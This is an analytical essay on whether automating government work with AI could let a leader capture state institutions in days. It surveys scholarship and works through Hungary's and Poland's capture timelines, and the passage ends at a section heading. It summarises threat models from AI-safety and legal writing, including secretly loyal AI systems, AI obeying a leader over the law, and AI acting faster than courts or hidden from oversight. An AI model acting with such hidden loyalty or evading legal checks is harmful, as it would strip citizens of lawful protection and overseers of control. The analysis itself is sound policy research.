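# Could automating the civil service and law enforcement turn state capture from years into days?

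## What state capture is, and the argument that AI could speed it up

State capture happens when one leader, party or group turns public institutions that should serve the law and the public into its own instruments. These institutions can be courts, ministries, tax offices, police forces or election commissions. They keep their names and most of their legal powers after capture, but use those powers for the captor. A captured tax office, for example, might audit the government's critics and leave its friends alone. Elected leaders who have captured institutions in recent decades have usually needed years, because they had to remove officials, find loyal replacements who could do the work, take over courts, and put up with delay from the officials who stayed.

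Since early 2025, several writers on security, law and AI have argued that AI could remove most of that delay. If AI systems did an office's work, whoever controlled them could change what the office does by changing the systems' instructions, and a single instruction might do what used to require a purge of staff. How far that holds depends partly on what counts as capture, but more on how the office came to use AI.

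### The word and its two meanings

The term "state capture" comes from the study of post-communist economies in the 1990s and first referred to the actions of companies. *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank working paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, described firms that had shaped the rules of the game to their own advantage, with considerable harm to society, and called the result a "capture economy". *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* defines state capture as the effort of firms to shape laws, policies and regulations by illicit means. An oligarch who pays for a favourable privatisation law would be a typical case. Bribing an inspector to ignore an existing law would not count, because the bribe changes how an official applies the rule, not the rule itself. Hellman and colleagues called this administrative corruption.

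Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, notes that scholars now also apply the term "state capture" to South Africa under Jacob Zuma, Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Hungary under Viktor Orbán, among others, and that in many such countries politicians seem to have driven the process more than businesspeople did. In this "politics-led" capture, officeholders bend the state for their own benefit, and there may be no outsider paying bribes. They also reach further than the old oligarchs did. Besides shaping laws, they control how laws are carried out, mainly through appointments and budgets, and they disable the bodies that might hold them to account, such as courts, auditors and the press.

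The argument about AI concerns this newer sense of state capture, and mostly implementation, because officials carry out that part. Saunders and Malone give a definition that fits in *State Capture*, a guide for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. They describe captors who control or influence state institutions so much that the institutions use public power for the captors' private interests at the public's expense. The captors may be inside the state, outside it, or both.

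Usage of the term "state capture" is still unsettled, and much of what is known about how long capture takes is in studies that don't use the term. Ismail (2025) reports that people generally take it to mean high-level corruption in which the executive colludes with a narrow circle of wealthy businesspeople. GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, noticed at an academic conference that many scholars who study leaders amassing power don't use the term. They write instead about democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens checks on power, mostly through legal means. Or they write about "executive aggrandizement", which Brookings describes as a leader expanding power past the checks of legislature and courts or interfering with the independence of the civil service.

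### Coups and ordinary government

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-assisted seizures of power at the research institute Forethought, described two kinds of coup in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). In a military coup, senior officers send troops to important buildings, announce on the radio that they have won, and succeed if the rest of the army believes them. The change is abrupt and illegal. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and has the law rewritten to centralise power, and there may be no single day on which it happened. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the country's checks and balances disappeared over the following 10 to 20 years. Carrier and Carothers (2025) see the same gradual pattern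 in many countries over the past two decades.

State capture resembles an executive coup and is often how one proceeds, but it concerns whom the institutions serve rather than who rules. Capture can be partial, as when a leader controls the prosecutors but never the judges. Soldiers can also take over the government without capturing many of its institutions. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was run that the officers eventually handed power back.

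State capture is harder to distinguish from ordinary political control. Democracies expect ministers to tell officials what to do. *Administrative Backsliding Accompanies Democratic Backsliding*, by Moynihan, describes the usual bargain, in which politicians set broad goals and career officials bring the knowledge needed for thousands of technical decisions a day. A career official is a civil servant who is hired on merit, stays when governments change, and can be dismissed only for stated reasons. A government that wins an election and changes a welfare agency's priorities is keeping to that bargain. Saunders and Malone warn that capture can be hard to tell from robust partisan politics, because captors will always offer a legitimate reason when challenged. To avoid seeing capture everywhere, Dávid-Barrett also requires evidence that the captor intended to gain from a policy and acted to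 bring that about, since policies often benefit people unintentionally.

An elected government that replaces its predecessor's top advisers is not capturing the state. An adviser's job is to help the current government carry out its programme, and nobody expects advisers to be neutral between parties. It would start to look more like capture if the government also replaced people further down who decide individual cases. Dávid-Barrett counts placing allies in key decision-making posts in the civil service and the regulators among the standard tools of capture.

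A government that dismisses election officials is more suspect, because those officials run elections in which it is competing. Saunders and Malone name electoral bodies as both a defence against capture and a target of it, and they suggest giving the opposition, or others outside government, a part in appointments. The presumption is therefore against the government, but it can be rebutted. Election officials can be incompetent or corrupt, and dismissing one would not meet the definition if the government stated a cause, the official could appeal, and the opposition could accept the replacement.

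When a new government removes loyalists its predecessor left behind, the removals are hard to classify, because they look like a purge but may undo an earlier capture. A government can capture a state for the years after it leaves office. Saunders and Malone treat an over-rigid constitution as one way of doing so, citing Fiji's 2013 constitution, which the military government put in place and which is in effect impossible to amend. Loyalists with secure tenure can serve the same purpose. Removing them may restore a neutral office or may only put it under the new government's control. An observer often cannot tell which on the day of the dismissals. The difference shows only later, in whether the posts go to people chosen on merit and whether those people apply the law to the new government's friends.

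### Why an order is not enough

Suppose a president orders the tax authority to investigate the donors of a rival party. One person has to draw up the list, another has to open the files, a lawyer has to find a ground for each audit, and supervisors have to sign. All of them learn what is going on, and any of them can ask for the instruction in writing.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay in The Atlantic, that American presidents' sweeping orders often have no real effect until public servants change their behaviour. (DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk in the second Trump administration.) They describe the number of officials, and the fact that officials usually outlast presidents, as "ballast". Part of that ballast is discretion, the room that law and instructions leave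 an official to decide how to act in a case. No statute settles everything, so a great deal of policy consists of the separate decisions of many officials.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar and former Justice Department lawyer Alan Rozenshtein adds that scale makes control difficult, because one president has to try to supervise some 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, the general who was to succeed him, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, "And nothing will happen." Some officials who fail to act are foot-dragging, which means they delay, make minimal effort, leak or refuse because they object. Others, Rozenshtein says, just do not know what the president wants.

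Government employees also have their own reasons to refuse illegal orders. In their research agenda *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that American law protects employees who refuse to break it, that a later administration may prosecute those who broke it, and that people bring moral and political commitments to work. Employees can also expose wrongdoing. The My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because employees or officers spoke up.

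Dictators face a version of the same problem. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson on 80,000 Hours, remarked that even a ruler like Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the guns alone. But dependence on officials restrains a ruler only to the extent that they can refuse orders without losing too much themselves. Dávid-Barrett describes appointees who know they would lose their posts for disloyalty, and who work out what their patron wants and do it without being asked. This kind of patronage gives a leader much of the control that AI would provide if the argument is right, but the leader has to build it one appointment at a time.

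### The argument in five premises

No single author sets out the whole case for rapid capture. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Capture was slow mainly because of staff.
2. AI can do the staff's work.
3. The AI will obey whoever controls it.
4. Whoever controls it can redirect it everywhere at once.
5. The remaining checks cannot react in time.

Schneier and Sanders give a simple version of the first premise. They write that firing and replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, whereas swapping one AI for another, or modifying the rules it works by, would be much simpler. Rozenshtein goes further and calls the real constraint on presidential power "practical, not constitutional". That is too strong as a description of history. In many democracies a change to the constitution needs a two-thirds majority, and governments that had one have moved quickly with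 human staff. Dávid-Barrett reports that the Rajapaksa government in Sri Lanka, like Orbán's in Hungary, began wide-ranging constitutional changes immediately on returning to power. The slow part was winning the votes. Getting past a veto point, which is a body or procedure that a change must legally pass, takes time whether people or AI systems staff the ministries.

Recent American experience also complicates the premise. In *Autocracy in America*, Moynihan cites an analysis by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who ranks the democratic erosion under the second Trump administration as arguably the fastest in the recent history of the developed world. His measures include the independence of the civil service and the political prosecution of opponents. AI did not cause this erosion; O'Keefe and colleagues observed in May 2026 that it had yet to transform how the executive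 branch works. Staff do slow state capture, but they are one of several constraints, and a determined leader can make some progress while they are still in place.

These writers assume quite different levels of AI capability. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and cyber offence. They wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five to ten years. O'Keefe and colleagues consider agents that could do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. Rozenshtein assumes much less capable AI. He told Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, that his claim concerns the AI of the next three to five years, not superintelligence.

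The AI an office needs depends on how much judgement its tasks take. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow a three-level scale from earlier research on public administration. AI gathers and simplifies data at the lowest level, advises a human who decides at the middle level, and decides alone at the top. They thought the top level suitable only for clear, repeatable and fairly simple decisions, and found that most of the uses American agencies had declared were on the lower two. Their view of the top level is now dated, because they wrote when a leading model could solve about half the problems in a standard test of software repair, and models have improved enormously since. Their larger idea, that an agency could employ "artificial bureaucrats" to fill whole roles once AI can exercise judgement across complex work, holds up better. Software alone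 could then replace the person who decides a benefit claim, but replacing the officer who knocks on a door would also take robots, which the Forethought authors expect.

People who make this argument disagree most about whether AI systems will be obedient by default, though they seldom say so. O'Keefe and colleagues think they will be. A software agent has no career to lose and cannot be imprisoned, and unless the law requires otherwise, they expect developers to optimise it for obedience to its principals and ultimately to the president. They also think it will not leak to the press, because developers will build it to keep government secrets. In the Forethought report, Davidson and his co-authors write that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure, especially in government and the military, to make them follow the law and ethical norms.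 They fear that a leader could overcome this pressure. They describe a popular president who announces the use of AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put presidential directives first with only minimal legal checks, and persists despite media outcry and resignations until the courts allow it.

This open loyalty is the first of three dangers in the report. The second is secret loyalty, where the AI seems to serve the institution but works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI than everybody else and use it to outmanoeuvre opponents. All three could help someone seize a state, but only open loyalty is necessary for the argument about officials. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state could press for government systems trained to be loyal to that person rather than to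 the constitution, while the same systems replace the staff who might have objected.

The phrase "whoever controls it" also leaves open who has control. Schneier and Sanders point out that a handful of companies decide how the most widely used models behave, and could bias them in ways outsiders can't see. They think political leaders can pressure those companies, which also have their own reasons to seek favour. Control might therefore rest with a president, a supplier, or a president who has intimidated a supplier. The premise also fails wherever an agency uses law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal orders, even from its principal.

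Schneier and Sanders imagine welfare programmes that start to favour one group after "a single prompt change", and immigration agencies that pick new targets after one instruction. They presumably mean a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys an AI model gives it, usually unseen by the people it deals with. If a thousand copies of a model decide claims under one system prompt, an edit reaches all of them as soon as it goes live. But if each agency has bought its own system from its own supplier, there is no single prompt to edit.

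Rozenshtein describes a different route to central control. His lecture lists five ways AI could strengthen the presidency. In the last, which he calls the most dramatic, AI acts as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. An agency would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation. A president has time to consider perhaps 20 or 30 big issues, but the model would also predict the president's position on matters like wetlands permits, organic labels and rural broadband. Someone could keep it accurate by occasionally checking a sample of its answers with the president.

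In this version, officials keep their jobs, and they and their superiors get AI assessments of whether their work matches what the president would want. Rozenshtein thinks the monitoring part has already begun. By his account, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about resignation, and used AI to judge whether the weekly tasks they reported were critical. If that is right, the second premise matters less than it first seems. But his version still leaves some human check on the president, because an official who knows exactly what the president wants can refuse to do it or call a journalist.

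This kind of speed is not in itself capture. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that it could let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly, and the adviser case above would be no different if software gave the advice. The same system could carry out an instruction to process disability claims in a new order, which is ordinary government, or an instruction to lose the claims of people in opposition districts, which is capture.

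Courts and the legislature may also be too slow to check AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI systems acting together at superhuman speed could finish an unlawful act before a judge can forbid it, so that the people harmed could only sue afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government. Rozenshtein imagines an American military AI that detects a foreign probe of the power grid at 3:47 in the morning and disrupts the attackers' networks within three minutes, before any officer hears of it, while congressional leaders find out from the news.

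His example is a one-time act, but capture has to last. A benefits system with a rigged rule must keep applying the rule week after week, and every week gives a court another chance to stop it. The premise is strongest for actions that nobody can undo and for actions that nobody outside can see. Even a fast court can't rule on a hidden action that no one has brought to it. O'Keefe and colleagues have a good case on hidden actions, because they combine their worry about speed with worries about the loss of whistleblowers and about AI systems that may act online without revealing that they belong to the government.

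### Days from when?

Most of this argument concerns offices where AI already does the work. Installation time is how long it takes to put AI systems in charge of work that officials did, and redirection time is how long it takes to change what an installed system does. On a strong reading, a state still staffed by people could be captured within days, so both times would have to be short. On a weak reading, the state could be captured within days once the AI is in place, however long installation took.

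The four main texts all support the weak reading.

| Source | What must be in place first | What it offers on the pace of getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | AI in place of human workers across government | No timetable; a human purge comes first |
| Forethought | AI better than top experts, at work in government or the military | Full automation not "overnight", though crises could rush it |
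| O'Keefe and colleagues | Obedient agents doing officials' tasks | Slow; government likely to lag private firms for some time |
| Rozenshtein | A model of the president's preferences built into agencies' daily work | Choices made "incrementally", with tools from today or the next few years |

Schneier and Sanders write that future leaders may redirect government "at the press of a button" if AI has widely replaced human workers. They place this ability after Trump's purge of the civil service, which they guess might be the last one a president needs. Quoted without this context, the line is easy to mistake for the strong reading.

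The remarks on emergencies come closest to suggesting that state capture could take days. Hadshar and her Forethought co-authors think that a war, a pandemic or serious unrest could lead a head of state to deploy AI rapidly under emergency powers with little oversight. When 80,000 Hours pressed Hadshar on how slow military procurement usually is, she replied that this worried her more, because an institution with no habit of vetting such systems might go slowly for years and "then suddenly it's really fast". Neither she nor her co-authors said this would happen in days, and after a rushed purchase there would still be some way to go before the system was running a tax authority.

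Nobody in this group, then, defends the claim that a normally staffed state could fall within days. The weak reading still matters, because the years it allows for would not look like capture. A government could install AI for good reasons, such as clearing backlogs or answering the public in more languages, without purging staff or appointing loyalists, and a later government could redirect it. The election office in the earlier example would then have no officials to dismiss, so the dismissals that raised the alarm would never happen. Saunders and Malone's indicators of capture include relatives and allies in key posts, which outsiders can see, but outsiders could not see an edited system prompt unless someone gave them access to it.

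## Where the years went in Hungary and Poland

Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 are useful cases for testing the premise that capture was slow mainly because of staff. In both countries, an elected government worked through laws, votes and appointments that left a dated record. Both belonged to the European Union and had a career civil service and a constitutional court, but only Hungary's government could amend the constitution on its own.

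Four kinds of delay can hold up a step in state capture. The government may lack the legal authority to act and have to win votes or pass a law first. It then has to remove whoever holds the post, which a notice period, a fixed term or a court ruling may delay. Finding and seating a replacement can take more time. Finally, the people in post, including the new ones, may still not do what the government wants.

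### Hungary from 2010

In a campaign speech on 8 April 2010, Viktor Orbán promised that if Hungarians acted on Sunday, "we can wake up in another country as early as Monday morning". *Explaining Authoritarian Populist Behavior in Hungary*, a political science paper, quotes the speech and reports that his party, Fidesz, went on to win 263 of the 386 seats in parliament. A two-thirds majority required 258. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution, so Fidesz had the most important legal authority from its first day.

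Career officials lost their protection within three months. From 6 July 2010, a new act let government employers dismiss civil servants on two months' notice without giving a reason. This came close to at-will employment, in which an employer can dismiss someone without stating a cause and the employee has no independent body to appeal to. The Constitutional Court later summed up the act's purpose as the "simpler realisation of government endeavours".

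The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.M.C. v. Hungary* (2012) concerned one of the people who lost their jobs this way, a civil servant at an administrative inspectorate. Her employer dismissed her without giving a reason on 27 September 2010. She did not sue, because without a stated reason she had nothing to dispute, and the deadline passed a month later. Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the rule on 18 February 2011. It reasoned that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment will not openly defend a professional or legal view, which endangers the administration's neutrality between parties. But the annulment took effect only on 31 May, so ministries could keep dismissing people for another three and a half months. A second law, from December 2010, had extended the power to more civil servants. Diplomacy & Trade's *Constitutional Court limits govt rights to sack civil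 servants* reported that the court struck that law down with immediate effect. K.M.C. won in Strasbourg in July 2012, 21 months after her dismissal, and received damages.

The government had therefore been able to dismiss officials freely for almost eleven months, and the courts took that power away too late for many of the people affected. Meyer-Sahling and Toth (2020) collected data on more than 1,600 top Hungarian officials and found that appointments to top posts rose in 2010 and that turnover from then on was higher than between 1990 and 2010.

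In some offices, the government needed to replace only one person. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, became prosecutor general in 2010 and stayed until 2025. Scheppele (2026) writes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that Polt never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle during that time, however visible their corruption was. Prosecutors work in a hierarchy, so whoever leads them can stop a case without replacing the prosecutors who would have brought it.

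The Constitutional Court took much longer. It had 11 judges with nine-year terms, each elected by a two-thirds vote of parliament. The two-thirds rule was meant to make government and opposition agree on non-partisan judges, but according to *New Challenges to Constitutional Adjudication in Europe*, it worked only moderately well. In *The Political Orientation of the Members*, the legal scholar Szente found that judges voted fairly consistently with the party that had nominated them, so the old court was more a balance of two sides than a neutral body.

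Fidesz ended that balance by changing who could nominate judges. Until 2010 the nominating committee had one member from each parliamentary group, so the opposition had to agree to every name. In June 2010 parliament made the committee's seats proportional to party size, so a party with two-thirds of parliament could nominate and elect judges alone. Parliament elected the first judge under the new rule, István Stumpf, on 23 July. It then enlarged the court from 11 to 15 seats and in June 2011 elected five more judges, who took office on 1 September.

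These dates come from the *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015) by the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee. Even counting Mihály Bihari, a former member whom parliament had also elected under the new rule, the government had still chosen only seven of the 15 judges, one short of a majority. It gained its majority in April 2013, three years after the election, once two new nominees had replaced Bihari and another judge. Finding candidates caused none of the delay, since parliament elected one of the last two, László Salamon, in December 2012, more than two months before he could take his seat.

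The three organisations also compared 23 important decisions from before and after the change, asking whether each served the government's probable interests. None of the ten before April 2013 did, compared with ten of the 13 afterwards. The exact share means little, because all three organisations were critics of the government and they chose the cases and judged the interests themselves. The Fourth Amendment, which parliament adopted on 11 March 2013, also accounts for part of the swing. It wrote into the constitution several rules that the court had struck down, and it barred the court from reviewing the content of amendments. But the votes of individual judges make it hard to attribute the whole swing to the amendment. Six of the eight new judges took the government's side in more than 80% of the cases, while Stumpf did so in only about a third. The six had also written dissents supporting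 the government's side when they were in the minority.

The government was also changing the law during those three years. In 2010 it took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. According to *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026), parliament adopted a new constitution on 18 April 2011, a year after the election, following about nine days of debate that the opposition boycotted. Many policies were now set in "cardinal laws", which a later government could change only with its own two-thirds majority.

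Laws passed in 2011 then lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which by Saravakos's account forced about 274 of them out early. The Constitutional Court ruled against the change in 2012, while its longer-serving judges still had a majority, and the EU's Court of Justice did so on 6 November that year. Hungary compensated the judges rather than reinstating them. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court and a critic of the government's court reforms, lost that post three years before his fixed term ended. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in May 2014. *European Court rules against Hungarian government* (Diplomacy & Trade, 2014) described the ruling as likely to be mainly symbolic.

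Some of the later years were spent mainly on the press, not on officials or judges. Hungary's largest daily newspaper closed in 2016 after a change of owner, and on a single day in November 2018 the owners of about 476 pro-Fidesz outlets donated them to one foundation. Hungary's score on the V-Dem project's Liberal Democracy Index, which experts rate from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. Saravakos notes that it fell fastest in Orbán's first term, between 2010 and 2014. Three to four years is therefore a better estimate of how long it took to capture the state itself, excluding the press, than the 16 years Orbán spent in office.

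### Poland from 2015

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, on 25 October 2015. It also had a majority in the Senate, and President Andrzej Duda came from the party, so it could turn an ordinary bill into law within days. PiS did not have the votes to amend the constitution, which requires a two-thirds majority in the Sejm. That is 307 votes when everyone attends, 72 more than PiS had.

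As in Hungary, Poland's new government took control of the civil service early. An act of 30 December 2015 replaced competitions for senior posts with government appointment. It took effect on 23 January 2016, and the contracts of roughly 1,600 senior officials lapsed 30 days later unless their offices offered them new terms. By then, four months after the election, the government could remove senior officials at will.

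PiS could not enlarge the Constitutional Tribunal as Fidesz had enlarged its court, because the constitution fixes the number of judges at 15 and their terms at nine years. It fought over five vacancies instead. The outgoing Sejm had elected judges to all five in October 2015, although two of the seats would not fall vacant until December, after the new Sejm had met. Duda refused to swear in any of them. On 2 December the new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them overnight. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had the right to fill three of the seats but not the other two.

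PiS had thus elected three judges to seats that were already filled, and the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let them hear cases. Parliament responded with a series of laws on the Tribunal's procedure. One required at least 13 judges for a full bench when only 12 were sitting. The Tribunal struck that law down in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment. The stand-off lasted until Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges elected in the December vote, became president and admitted the three disputed judges, and PiS nominees soon had a majority.

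The fight took 14 months, less than half the time Fidesz needed. PiS was luckier with vacancies, and it was willing to disregard rulings, which a government able to rewrite the constitution seldom has to do. That disregard had legal consequences in 2021, when the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case brought by the company Xero Flor, that a panel with one of the three disputed judges was not a tribunal established by law.

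PiS next targeted the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes judges for appointment and promotion. Judges had chosen 15 of its 25 members. In July 2017 parliament passed a law that gave this choice to the Sejm, and another that would have cleared out the Supreme Court. After large street protests, Duda vetoed both. He signed revised versions in December, and the Sejm elected the council's 15 new members on 6 March 2018, more than two years after PiS came to power.

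The revised Supreme Court law lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 65. In July 2018 it forced 27 of the court's 72 judges to leave unless the president let them stay. One of them was the First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term the constitution guaranteed until 2020. Gersdorf came to work anyway. In October the European Commission took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice, which within three weeks ordered the government to suspend the law. Parliament repealed the change in November, and the judges went back to work. The EU court issued its final judgment against Poland in June 2019. The government got a First President it wanted only after Gersdorf's term ended, when President Duda appointed Małgorzata Manowska in May 2020.

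By then, many ordinary judges doubted the status of colleagues whom the new council had proposed, and some sent questions about it to the EU's court. In early 2020, a law made questioning a judge's status a disciplinary matter. More than four years after the election, the PiS government was still trying to get existing judges to accept what it had done.

### Which delay dominated

Measured from each party's election victory, the main steps took this long:

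| Step | Time since the election | What held it up | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: officials dismissible without reasons | Under 3 months | Passing a law, then two months' notice | Legal authority |
| Hungary: new constitution | 1 year | Drafting and a vote | Legal authority |
| Hungary: majority on the Constitutional Court | 3 years | Terms of sitting judges | Removal |
| Poland: senior civil service | 4 months | Passing a law, then 30 days | Legal authority |
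| Poland: presidency of the Constitutional Tribunal | 14 months | The president's remaining term | Removal |
| Poland: judicial council | 28 months | Presidential veto and redrafting | Legal authority |
| Poland: presidency of the Supreme Court | 4 years 7 months | A term set by the constitution, and an EU court order | Removal |

Most of the time went to removing people from their posts, and only judges took long to remove. The Hungarian and Polish governments gained power over career officials in under six months, because an ordinary law was enough to end the officials' protection. Judges' terms continued past the early laws, and the Polish government could not lawfully shorten those terms.

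Both governments gained legal authority quickly once they had the votes. The exception in the table is the Polish judicial council, where a president on the government's own side vetoed the bill. PiS lacked the votes to amend the constitution, which delayed it less than one might expect on the Tribunal, but more on the Supreme Court. When judges rejected a rule that Fidesz wanted, it could write the rule into the constitution. PiS had only statutes, which a court could suspend. The EU Court of Justice suspended its retirement law for judges, which lasted less than six months in practice. The same court ruled against Hungary's retirement law, but it issued no interim order, so most of the damage was permanent.

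Replacement hardly shows in the table because both parties had candidates for the top courts ready before the seats were free. Replacement in the ministries is harder to judge. Turnover among Hungary's top officials stayed high for years after 2010 under the same governing party. Toth, Kopecky and Spirova, in *Dismantling Democracy*, found a marked shift in patronage from 2010 in a larger set of more than 1,900 senior appointments between 1990 and 2022. Continuing turnover might mean that ministers kept failing to find people who were both loyal and able, or that they had found such people but preferred to keep them insecure. Turnover figures alone cannot show which. Boda and Hajnal (2025), in *The illiberal transformation of government bureaucracies*, argue that such changes to central ministries do not move in only one direction toward a new equilibrium, which is consistent with replacement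 being slow and never quite finished.

The delay in getting judges to comply is the hardest to put a date on, because reluctance, unlike a law, has no effective date. Six of the eight new judges on the Hungarian court were compliant when they joined. Stumpf mostly did not side with the government, and another nominee, Péter Szalay, did so in only 57% of the cases that the three organisations studied. The Polish courts never fully complied.

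The premise that staff made capture slow is therefore weak if "staff" means career officials, whom the two governments brought under control soonest. It is stronger if "staff" includes judges, but judges caused delay through their tenure, not the amount of work they did. Giving their work to software would not have ended Rzepliński's term any earlier.

Fidesz and PiS may have moved fast in the ministries because they took the senior posts and left most of the staff below in place. Nobody knows how long it would have taken to make every tax office and benefits counter serve the party. A leader who wanted that much control would depend far more on ordinary staff, so AI would save more time. But the two timelines show that a government can remove most of the checks on its power without controlling the civil service that far down.

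These steps could also have taken less time. In 2010 Fidesz had the majority it needed to end the sitting judges' terms by constitutional amendment. It chose to add seats and wait, perhaps because dismissing all the judges at once would have looked worse in Brussels. Soon afterward it used its two-thirds majority to move quickly against judges. Governments elsewhere have dismissed thousands of officials in a day.

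### How slowly capture comes undone

PiS lost its majority in the autumn of 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December. Within a week the culture minister had dismissed the heads of public television and radio, on a legal basis that PiS and several lawyers disputed. The coalition could not change the courts as quickly, because its 248 seats in the Sejm were enough to pass a bill but 28 short of the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. Duda remained president until August 2025, and voters elected Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed, to succeed him.

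In her July 2026 essay, Scheppele writes that PiS supporters still filled the Tribunal, which could block any measures that got past the president. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had also rejected the government's first plans for the judiciary because they would have selectively breached Polish laws that the Commission had earlier told PiS not to pass. Scheppele finds only modest gains well into the coalition's four-year term. PiS took control of the Tribunal in 14 months, and its opponents had still not regained it after more than twice that time.

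State capture looked harder to reverse in Hungary than in Poland. Fidesz had ruled for 16 years and had given its appointees terms of six, nine or twelve years. When Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won the election of 12 April 2026, all 15 constitutional judges owed their seats to Fidesz, and by Scheppele's count only five of their terms would end within four years. A Fiscal Council of three Fidesz appointees could veto the budget, and the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could dissolve parliament if there was no budget by 31 March.

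But Tisza, unlike Tusk, has a large majority and governs alone. It won 54% of the vote and, because the electoral system heavily rewards the winner, 70% of the seats (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, sees Hungary as different from Poland and other recent cases because of both the long entrenchment and the new government's unusual power to reverse it.

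The government took office on 12 May, 30 days after the vote, the fastest start since 1990 according to SEE Focus (2026). Magyar told the president, Tamás Sulyok, to resign by the end of the month, but Sulyok refused. On 22 June the government published a 17th amendment to the constitution. Parliament passed it on 13 July (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026) by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent (New Vision, *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*, 2026). Writing before the vote, Scheppele had expected Sulyok to send any such amendment to the Constitutional Court, which she thought might block it. Instead he signed it, saying he had no choice if he respected the letter of the law, and was out of office by 19 July (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional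 amendment*, 2026), four weeks after the draft was published.

The same amendment restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. Fidesz had abolished it in 2013, which let its own nominees stay on. Four of the 15 judges lost their seats, including Polt, the former prosecutor general, who had become the court's president in 2025 with a term until 2037. The amendment also cut judges' terms from twelve years to nine, let them elect their own president again, and ended the Fiscal Council's veto, as OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) explains. The sitting prosecutor general resigned after repeated demands from Magyar.

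Parliament elected Tisza's first constitutional judge, Pál Sonnevend, on 27 July, almost the same date on which Fidesz had elected its first in 2010. On 15 September it added five more by 137 votes to 6 (Molnár 2026, *Alkotmánybíróvá választották a Tisza öt jelöltjét*). Tisza had then filled six of the court's 15 seats in five months, when ordinary turnover would have opened only five in four years. It was still two judges short of a majority, and other Fidesz appointees have years left in their terms. According to Scheppele, the president of the Supreme Court and the head of the media regulator serve until 2030, and the head of the audit office until 2034. Carothers expects the recovery of public assets to be long and difficult, partly because much of the corruption was legal.

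As with any purge of a predecessor's loyalists, it is hard to tell whether all this undoes a capture or begins another. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Hungary*, objected that the public had five days to comment on the amendment, and it compared the age limit to the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011. HRT reported in *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) that critics also saw Orbán's methods in Sonnevend's hurried election. The choice of judges counts somewhat in the government's favour. The five from September include two professors, a serving Supreme Court judge and the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch, who told a parliamentary committee that the court was captive and its dignity had to be restored. But one party again picked the judges alone, and none of them has yet had to rule on much that the government cares about.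 For president, Tisza nominated Baka, the judge whom Orbán's government had removed from the Supreme Court.

Repairing a captured state quickly does not make the repair last. Scheppele cites research on democracies that were captured and then recovered during the past thirty years. Nine in ten of them went through another autocratic episode within five years.

Fixed terms slowed both the governments that captured the state and their successors, because a fixed term protects whoever holds the post. The strength of that protection depended on who could change the rule that guaranteed it. In Hungary, a two-thirds majority cut short Baka's term at the Supreme Court in 2011, and a different one cut short Polt's at the Constitutional Court in 2026. In Poland, neither side had the votes to change the rules, so Gersdorf served until 2020, with help from an EU court order, and PiS's judges could still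 obstruct Tusk. Career officials in both countries were protected only by ordinary statute, which a simple majority could repeal.

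## Fast purges and the cost of replacing people

The governments of Hungary and Poland waited years for some judges' terms to end, but other governments have removed judges in a day. Germany in 1933, Turkey in 2016 and El Salvador in 2021 all purged officials quickly without AI. Governments still have to find people to do the work afterwards, which took years in Turkey's courts.

### Three fast purges

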